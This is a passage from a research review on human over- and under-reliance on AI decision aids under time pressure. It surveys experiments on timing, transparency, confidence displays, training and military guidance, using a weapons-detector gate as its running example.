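Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but also lead to under-reliance. When participants first answered wrongly and then saw correct advice from the model, they kept their own answer 41% of the time. When the advice was on screen from the start, participants rejected only 6% of the model's correct answers. This comparison makes delayed advice look worse than it should, because the delayed advice appeared only on pairs where participants had already disagreed with it.

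The totals in the table are more mixed. Judging first led to fewer rejections of correct answers, but people ended up sharing 28 of the model's mistakes instead of 21. In 19 of those 28 cases, nothing on the screen prompted them to look again. Participants knew that the advice appeared only after a disagreement, so when it didn't appear they could infer that the model agreed, much as the AI's matching errors reassured the pathologists. Each person met only three wrong answers from the model in each condition, and the difference in overall accuracy was not significant.

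This design could suit work under a deadline because people had to deal with the advice on only about 15% of pairs. But those are the hardest pairs, and each needs a second decision. The design also doesn't work with an aid that filters what people see. If a guard sees camera 31 only when the model flags it, the guard knows the model's answer before looking.

### More time where the aid is less sure

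An operator with a queue of cases can keep the total time fixed and divide it unevenly. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, proposed spending the least time on cases where the aid is confident and the most on cases where it is unsure. The two times have to fit the budget:

average time = (share of unsure cases × long time) + (share of confident cases × short time)

Suppose the guard has 200 seconds for 20 flagged images, and the detector's confidence is low for five of them. Dividing the time equally would give each image ten seconds. If the guard instead spends four seconds on each of the 15 high-confidence images, 28 seconds remain for each of the other five.

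Rastogi and colleagues prove that this split is the best of its kind if two assumptions hold. Extra time must not make the person and aid together less accurate on the unsure cases, or more accurate on the confident ones. The second assumption can hold if extra time leads people to reject good advice.

Their first experiment tested whether more time helps people move away from an aid's answer. Forty-seven online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using facts such as absences and past failures, with a working model's prediction already on the screen. The researchers reversed eight of the model's correct predictions, choosing cases where the workers should have known enough to notice. People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. They rejected about one in ten of the other predictions regardless of time, so the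 extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree in general. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the fitted trend is compatible with a rise of about 2 to 27 percentage points.

The second experiment applied the method to 40 predictions, with 479 workers in five groups. The model lacked three useful facts that the workers could see. Workers without the aid had 25 seconds per prediction, and the aided groups averaged about 17.5.

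| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the model was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Same time for every prediction | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| 25 seconds when the model was unsure, 10 when confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the model's confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Reallocating time had almost no effect by itself. It helped only when a confidence label also showed people the reason for it, and then only on predictions where the model was unsure and wrong. No group saw the label without the change in timing, so the label alone may have produced the whole benefit. Even the best-performing group with the aid did much worse on those predictions than people without it.

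One problem was that only 70% of the model's confident predictions were right, which made them a poor choice for saving time. Workers who got the uneven times without the label also followed these predictions slightly less than the other groups did, perhaps because spending so long on the model's weakest cases gave them a low opinion of it.

The method suits queues of bags or tissue slides better than a gate, because a guard facing one possible gunman can't gain time by spending less on the next alert.

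### Showing the aid's reasons

A transparent aid displays how it reached its advice, which may let the operator find a mistake without redoing the whole analysis. Tatasciore and Loft tested transparency in a 2024 experiment in which people chose uninhabited vehicles for missions with the help of an aid. People used the aid less accurately and reported a heavier workload when they had 12 seconds per decision than when they had 25. A more transparent display made them better at deciding when to follow the advice, but it did not cancel the harm of the shorter deadline, probably because people need time to read the aid's reasons.

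*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a follow-up with 131 students and a 25-second limit. For each of 200 missions, the students compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them, allowing for conditions such as rain. The simulated aid was right 75% of the time. Its fuller display showed its calculated scores as bar charts, with a symbol for each condition it had taken into account. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the chart had no rain symbol, and a student could catch the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

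With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and reported less workload. They did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the display showed where the aid had gone wrong, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid in general. Transparency therefore reduced under-reliance but left over-reliance roughly unchanged. The fuller display is worth using with an accurate aid, but it offers little protection when the aid starts to fail.

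Operators might make better use of the reasons for an aid's advice if they could ask for them only when needed. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people choose the level of detail for each mission. People chose the fuller display 41% of the time. They chose it more often when missions seemed difficult, but not when the stakes were higher. This choice did not improve their decisions. Even a permanent full display only made people faster in these two studies, although the group's pooled analysis of its experiments found that it improved accuracy and reduced workload.

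An explanation may help operators less if they can't check it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then its explanation. Seeing the answer made them more accurate. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate, so under a deadline, reading it would have used up time without improving their answers.

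### Showing how sure the aid is

The gate detector could show uncertainty as a confidence score ("gun, 0.62"), a set of possible labels ("gun or phone") or a verbal probability ("probably a gun"). Each can mislead in a different way. The studies below did not measure how long people take to read each form, so the comparisons of reading time are informed guesses.

#### Scores and confidence labels

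A score is reliable only if it is calibrated for the particular gate and the current weather. People can read a score of 0.62 at a glance, but they need longer to decide what to do about it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that percentages have improved people's decisions in some earlier work but can be hard to interpret and act on.

A site can do some of that work in advance by sorting the scores into a few classes. In the 2024 follow-up on transparency, half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these meant 90% and 60%. This would help an ideal operator decide when to overrule the aid. If both errors are equally bad, such an operator would overrule "highly confident" advice only when their own evidence against it is stronger than 9 to 1, and "somewhat confident" advice only when that evidence is stronger than 1.5 to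 1.

When the aid was only somewhat confident, students who saw the labels rejected more of its wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its correct advice and took longer to decide, and overall they did no better than students who never saw the labels.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts this with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information made pilots less prone to automation bias when they got advice about ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it. A label that means "probably wrong" supports a simple rule like this, which is quick to apply. "Somewhat confident" advice that is still right 60% of the time is harder for an operator to use.

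For a confidence display to help, the operator also needs to know something that the aid doesn't. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which displaying the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. The guard, seeing the same 16 pixels as the aid, would probably struggle with the same cases too.

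#### Sets of possible labels

A set of possible labels can draw attention to an alternative that the guard had not considered. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction. Suppose the site has 1,000 images in which people have identified the object. The software records the probability that the model gave to each image's true label, then finds the cutoff that 90% of those probabilities exceed. If the cutoff is 0.08 and the model gives a new image 0.55 for "gun", 0.30 for "phone", 0.10 for "drill" and 0.05 for "torch", the screen displays "gun, phone or drill".

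Over many images like the original 1,000, about 90% of the sets will contain the true label. But this is an average over all objects. If only 1 object in 100 is a gun, the software could leave "gun" out of the set for every real gun and still reach 90%. For the 90% rate to hold for guns, the display at this gate needs a separate cutoff for guns and enough pictures of guns to set it.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial of conformal prediction sets. People were more accurate when the sets grew with the model's uncertainty than when the sets had a fixed size and met the same guarantee, so they evidently learned something useful from the size of the set.

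*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. The set "gun or phone" looks the same whether the odds are even or nine to one, though the guard may need to treat those cases very differently. Sets also get longer, and take more time to read, when the model is less sure, which is when the guard most needs that time to study the picture.

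#### Words

A message such as "Probably a gun" is quick to read and needs no arithmetic, but it can mislead if the guard and the software's designers mean different things by "probably". British intelligence analysts address this with the Probability Yardstick, which assigns each phrase a probability range. "Likely", for example, means 55–75%.

Vague hedging can make people more cautious without helping them judge which of an AI's answers are right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises earlier work in which hedged wording made people less confident and less willing to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate. The hedges seem to have reduced reliance on right and wrong answers alike, as many remedies for over-reliance do.

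Showing uncertainty in finer detail does not necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with a language model, compared uncertainty marked on small pieces of text, on the relations between things in the answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marking small pieces made people agree with the AI more. Marking relations made them click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the uncertainty markings instead of checking for themselves. Uncertainty displays can therefore increase automation bias, even though they are meant to prevent it.

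#### One rating for busy readers

The Alan Turing Institute's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines a slower version of the problem, how intelligence reports should tell senior British officials about the limits of AI-based findings. It proposes that analysts reduce the technical measures, such as error rates, to the model's accuracy and its past consistency, then combine these two into one confidence rating. The rating would help analysts choose the words from the Yardstick, and readers could ask for the technical detail.

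Sixteen officials took part in an election security exercise that used invented AI outputs. Their technical knowledge varied widely, and those who knew more dominated the discussion. One of the others said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". The officials wanted other evidence to back up the AI and trusted it more to identify events than to explain their causes.

Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out tactical decisions, so their proposals remain untested on people who have only ten seconds to decide. Their idea of presenting information in layers should still carry over. A guard could see one agreed phrase during the alert, and a supervisor could study the error rates afterwards. But a single rating hides why the aid is unsure. A detector that is always mediocre and one that is excellent except in rain might both get "medium", but checking for rain would help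 the guard only with the second.

### When should a chatbot join in?

People who have minutes instead of seconds also face the choice between seeing advice first and making their own judgement first. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 online participants to play city council members considering a settlement offer from a company that had polluted the local water. Participants read seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay defending their decision.

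Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay based on a set of documents. They could use a GPT-4o chatbot, loaded with all the documents, for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of how trustworthy the sources were.

| Chatbot available | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
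|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did best if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes did better if they started without it. The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the individual differences in the table are not statistically significant. With 10 minutes, early and continuous access were significantly better than late access, but not than no access. With 30 minutes, none of the differences between the four groups' scores was significant.

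Extra time may have helped some groups more because they used it to develop their own arguments. Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments in each essay that had not come from the chatbot. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people who started alone produced about two more such arguments on average, while those who started with the chatbot produced almost no more. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of the documents than those who never had it.

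When there was enough time, participants who got the chatbot late wrote less one-sided essays than those who worked without it, with about as many arguments. Some used the last ten minutes to add points against their own position. When participants had only 10 minutes in total, the last third was just over three minutes, which 38% of the late-access group said they couldn't use effectively.

This experiment provides little evidence about over-reliance, because the researchers did not make the chatbot give wrong advice. It does suggest that judging first helps only when people have time both to form a view and to reconsider it.

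### Weighing the designs

The most direct evidence about deadlines comes from the experiments by Rastogi, by Tatasciore and Loft, and by Zhi, which varied how much time people had. None of them gave people less than ten seconds. Most of the other results come from people under little time pressure, and a design that helped them could still fail under time pressure at the gate.

| Design | Benefit | Cost | Time | Strength of evidence |
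|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | Less acceptance of wrong advice that the operator sees | Less acceptance of correct advice after a disagreement; shared mistakes can go unnoticed | None extra for radiologists, about 14 seconds per alien puzzle | Moderate: several tasks and one group of professionals, but few deadlines |
| More time when the aid is unsure | More of its unsure mistakes caught, if people also see its confidence | No overall gain; hurried checks of confident mistakes | Same total | Weak: one task, and the effects of time and label are mixed together |
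| Reasons that the operator can check | More correct advice accepted | No better at rejecting wrong advice | Often faster | Fairly strong, but mostly from one research group and one kind of task |
| Letting the operator choose the detail | None found | One more choice to make | Unclear | Weak: two studies |
| Confidence labels | More wrong advice rejected when confidence is low | More correct advice rejected too | Slower when confidence is low | Mixed: most useful when "low" means "probably wrong" |
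| Set of possible labels | Better accuracy than with sets of a fixed size | Can omit rare targets; no clear rule for using it | Probably longer when the aid is unsure | Limited: one randomised trial |
| Verbal probability | Needs no arithmetic | Vague hedges lower acceptance without improving accuracy | Probably short | Weak for quick decisions |
| Chatbot from the start | Better essays than with late access when time is short | Little gain from extra time, and poorer memory of the documents | Suits 10 minutes better than 30 | Limited: one large experiment, with no planted errors |

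## What rules and training can operators use?

The guard at the gate must use whatever display the site bought, but can choose what to look at first, whom to ask and which action to take first. A rule for a ten-second decision must be short enough to remember under stress and end in an action the guard can take before time runs out. The table lists five candidate rules.

| Rule | What the guard would do | Support |
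|---|---|---|
| Look before reading the label | Name the object from the picture, then read the label | Tested, but mostly without short deadlines |
| Ask how common the target is here | Remember what share of this gate's alerts are real | Inferred from base-rate arithmetic |
| Ask whether the scene is unlike the aid's tests | Compare the scene with a short list of known trouble spots | Partly tested, on a language model and not a sensor |
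| Seek a second independent source | Radio a colleague who can see the visitor directly | Tested, with mixed results |
| Gain time when the action is irreversible | Close the inner door before calling armed police | Recommended, and inferred from experiments on time |

### Five short rules

Looking at the evidence before seeing an AI's advice protects people from some wrong advice, but it can also make them less accurate when the advice is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions about which an AI model was unsure, 76 of which it had got wrong. Some saw the model's two leading answers, while others worked on parts of each question without seeing any answers. Where the model was right, those who saw its answers were more accurate by 25.1 percentage points. Where it was wrong, the two groups did not differ significantly. The paper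 interprets this as over-reliance, because people who saw wrong answers adopted them more often than not.

The rule has another weakness at the gate, because the guard knows from the alert itself that the model has found something. If the system flags knives and unattended bags as well as guns, the guard can still name the object before reading the model's label. If it flags only guns, the guard already knows what the model has reported, so the rule can only encourage a careful look.

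A guard can't work out a base rate in ten seconds, so the site would have to calculate it in advance and tell the guard, for example, that "one alert in six here is a gun". Knowing a figure like that may not change what people do. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified fictitious tissue samples with a simulated AI that was wrong on one sample in six. Students who were told nothing about its accuracy later estimated its error rate at 22%, which was fairly close, but they still made more errors than the informed groups on the samples it got wrong. The effect of a stated figure can also fade. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes an experiment in which an aid's stated accuracy strongly affected trust until people had seen the aid at work. It may be better to turn the figure into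 an instruction, such as to close the inner door on an unsupported alert but not normally call the police.

A guard has good reason to ask whether a scene is unlike the aid's tests, since gun detectors trained on staged footage did very badly on real crimes, but the guard doesn't know what the supplier tested. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) taught people descriptions of the questions that a language model tends to get wrong, then had them predict its failures. Their predictions improved on ten subjects, nine of which the descriptions had specifically mentioned, and got worse on four. People seem able to use a list that names the case in front of them, and much less able to extend it to other cases. "Umbrellas in rain" is therefore a more useful entry in a list of an aid's errors than "unusual conditions".

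A second opinion can lead people to reject good advice along with bad. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people received an AI's recommendation and could also get a second opinion. When the second opinion always appeared alongside the recommendation, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose, whether the second opinion came from a person or another model. When people could decide for themselves when to ask another person, over-reliance fell in some cases without a rise in under-reliance. This is a reason to let guards radio a colleague when in doubt rather than attach a second opinion to every alert.

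Splitting one aid's advice into parts does little to help people judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment from November, tested displays that broke an AI's advice down by the kinds of data behind it. The displays changed how often people followed the AI, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people overrode about 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its right advice. At that accuracy, overriding improves results only if people reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate they reject right advice.

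Agreement can also mislead operators. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. The guard can judge a second source by asking whether the same blur could have caused both sources to be wrong. By this test, a colleague standing at the gate is a sound check, unlike one watching the same feed.

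The evidence for using a reversible step to gain time is less direct. Workers in Rastogi's study rejected more of a model's planted errors when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10, and the earlier calculations for the gate showed that a careful check can be worth the delay. Neither result comes from operators who first took a reversible step and then used the time gained.

### A decision tree for the gate

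The fast-and-frugal tree below combines three of the rules: looking first, seeking a second source and gaining time. It is an illustration, not a tested procedure. "Act" means calling armed police and closing the inner door. "Check" means closing the door, then looking at another camera or waiting for a colleague's answer. "Wait" means leaving the door open and keeping the visitor on screen. The guard starts when the system raises an alert:

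1. From the picture alone, can I name a harmless object? If yes, **wait**. If no, go on.
2. Does a source that doesn't depend on this camera also point to a weapon? If yes, **act**. If no, or if nobody has answered, go on.
3. Will closing the inner door keep this visitor away from other people? If yes, **check**. If no, **act**.

Suppose the alert is true and a visitor has taken a pistol from a bag. The guard sees a dark shape but can't tell what it is. A colleague beside the gate radios that the visitor has a gun, so the guard acts at the second question. If the colleague had seen nothing, the guard would have closed the door and kept looking, and the police would have set out later.

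Suppose the visitor is an electrician with a drill. The guard recognises the battery pack in a clear picture and waits, but in rain the guard may not be able to identify the object. The colleague doesn't answer in time, so the guard closes the door, sees on a second camera that the object is a drill, and reopens it. The electrician loses a minute, and no armed officers come.

The tree fails completely when the detector silently misses a weapon. The visitor's hand covers most of the pistol and the detector raises no alert, so the guard, who is watching another feed, never reaches the first question. The site could let guards start at the second question whenever a colleague reports a weapon, but this would help only if a colleague saw the pistol.

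The earlier example of 10,000 visitors, 100 of them armed, illustrates the trade-offs. Assume that the first question works as well as the hurried check did, so the guard dismisses 30% of the false alerts and 5% of the true ones. Assume that a second source then indicates a weapon for half of the remaining guns and 2% of the remaining harmless objects, and that the door always helps.

| Result | Armed visitors | Unarmed visitors |
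|---|---|---|
| No alert | 5 | 9,405 |
| Wait | 5 | 148 |
| Act | 45 | 7 |
| Check | 45 | 340 |

The guard would call the police immediately 52 times instead of 590, and 45 of those 52 calls would be justified. But ten armed visitors would get past instead of five, and the police would start later for another 45. If dismissed guns are the main concern at a site, the first exit could be changed from "wait" to "check", but this would mean closing the door about 153 more times.

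These figures depend heavily on the second source being independent, and a colleague who has only heard the alert isn't an independent source. The police at Kenwood High School were misled in a similar way. A guard can also get the third question wrong by forgetting about the queue outside, and may then lock thirty people out with a gunman.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Training has most clearly helped with silent misses, where an aid fails to report a fault. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. A scripted aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in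 training.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% made an omission error, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The students who had seen misses had also looked up more information while the aid was silent, making about 19 requests a minute compared with 14.

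At the next miss, the two groups had similar error rates (22% and 18%), apparently because the other group had learned the same lesson from one real miss. Learning this way is of little help at a gate, where the first miss may be the one that matters and the guard may never find out about it. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap at the first miss is too large to be easily explained by chance.

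The training did not help students reject wrong diagnoses. When the aid eventually gave one, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked up everything they needed to prove it wrong, so more checking would not have helped them. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment with the opposite result. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look around more when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed them.

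A guard would therefore need practice with both false alerts and misses. To simulate a miss, a site could play staged footage of a gun and suppress the alert. It would have to choose the miss rate carefully. If trainees see the detector miss one gun in five when the real rate is one in twenty, they may later spend too much time on feeds with no alerts.

The choice of practice cases may matter as much as their number. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) models a trainee as generally trusting or doubting the aid, but making exceptions for cases that resemble a remembered example. If that is roughly right, ten practice cases involving umbrellas will teach a guard when to trust the aid on umbrellas, but very little about other objects, such as drills. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* reports a 5% improvement from an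 earlier scheme in which people worked out for themselves where an aid went wrong, though that aid was simulated.

#### Teaching people about bias

Teaching people to recognise the conditions that produce bias has worked less well. *Training for Rapid Interpretation of Voluminous Multimodal Data* (Blunt, Stanley and Folds, 2008) reports four experiments for the US Army Research Institute in which student volunteers had to detect incidents quickly from information in many formats. The volunteers made all seven characteristic errors the researchers were looking for. Individuals trained to recognise the situations that lead to these errors did no better than a control group. Simply warning people that the task contained traps reduced their false alarms.

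Teams raised far fewer false alarms than individuals, but they also detected fewer real incidents, and trained teams reported the fewest of both. This looks more like a stricter threshold for reporting than a better ability to distinguish real incidents from false ones.

Warnings about AI raise the same doubt. In the first experiment by Vicente and Matute, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. Those who read about the errors made fewer mistakes than students who read neither statement, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the aided work, and the two wordings did not differ significantly. A general warning helped in a second experiment. In a third, with 243 people, warned participants still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. The task was easy to do unaided, so participants lost little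 by ignoring the AI. A guard who ignored a good detector because of a warning would lose much more.

Longer courses don't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

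Physicians who got the flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. If their scores fell only in the three cases with errors, they fell by about 28 points in those cases. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect physicians from the errors, even with more than twelve minutes per case.

Researchers have disagreed about whether instruction works. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. *Check the box!* (2023) describes a flight-simulation study in which people who were taught about automation bias and told to verify the system did better than a control group. In the same study, crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone. The two findings on instruction are compatible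 if instruction reduces the errors without eliminating them, which is also what Vicente and Matute found. Practice with real failures has produced larger effects than explanation, but none of these experiments required people to decide within ten seconds.

### Who may use the aid, and where?

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Red Cross both recommend controls on military decision aids, but they emphasise different stages. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) focuses on preparation before use. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use an aid, and prepare those forces to change its settings as conditions change. Operators involved in lethal operations should pass examinations suited to their role. Units should renew their certification regularly, and a designated officer should record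 incidents and share the lessons.

The ICRC wants militaries to preserve enough time for deliberation and to make sure users can cross-check an output against another source and, in practice, disregard that output. It says that relying on a single system's output is unlikely to satisfy the legal duty to assess all available information. It is partly concerned that one system may merge several steps that people used to take separately, leaving the user only to approve or reject the result.

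Neither body tested its recommendations on operators, though some have better indirect support than others. Limits on place and context make sense because detectors are less accurate in unfamiliar conditions. A separate qualification for using the aid also makes sense, because skill at the task is a poor guide to skill with the aid. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, some strong teams rejected too much good advice and some weak ones accepted too much bad advice, while middling teams struck the best balance. Regular certification could catch changes that follow a software update if examiners test people with the new version.

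Experiments support the ICRC's call for a second source, but they also found under-reliance. Its call for time is harder to turn into a rule because the ICRC doesn't say how much time is enough. CSET's advice is mainly for commanders who coordinate units and plan operations, and it doesn't cover systems that pick targets for an individual weapon. Someone with ten seconds to decide would depend on other people having followed the advice beforehand, such as a supervisor who turns the detector off in fog or a builder who puts in an inner door.

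### When waiting costs lives

Slow decisions also kill people. An attacker may start shooting while the guard waits for a colleague to answer, and a patrol may die because a gunner wanted a second look. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025), a report on systems used in Ukraine, Gaza and the American Maven project, accepts that faster decisions might bring humanitarian as well as strategic advantages. Always favouring delay would mean ignoring these losses because they are harder to attribute to anyone.

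The illustrative tree gives a rough idea of how much delay is worth accepting. Checking instead of calling could avoid 340 needless police calls but would delay 45 justified ones. Even if every check reached the right answer, this would be worthwhile only if each delay did less harm than about 7.5 needless calls. A minute's delay may well do less harm than that while the visitor is behind a closed door, but it almost certainly does more once the visitor is in a crowd, and the third question then leads the guard to act.

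The rule about irreversible actions has to apply to waiting as well as acting, since a massacre that a guard fails to stop is as irreversible as a police shooting. The rule favours waiting only when a quick, reversible step holds the danger back, or when the danger was never urgent. Many bombing targets, including the building in Minab, were never urgent, so "tactical patience" suits decisions about them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not have the option of waiting. Preparation months earlier could have helped them, such as practice with false alarms and a working radio link to someone with another radar.
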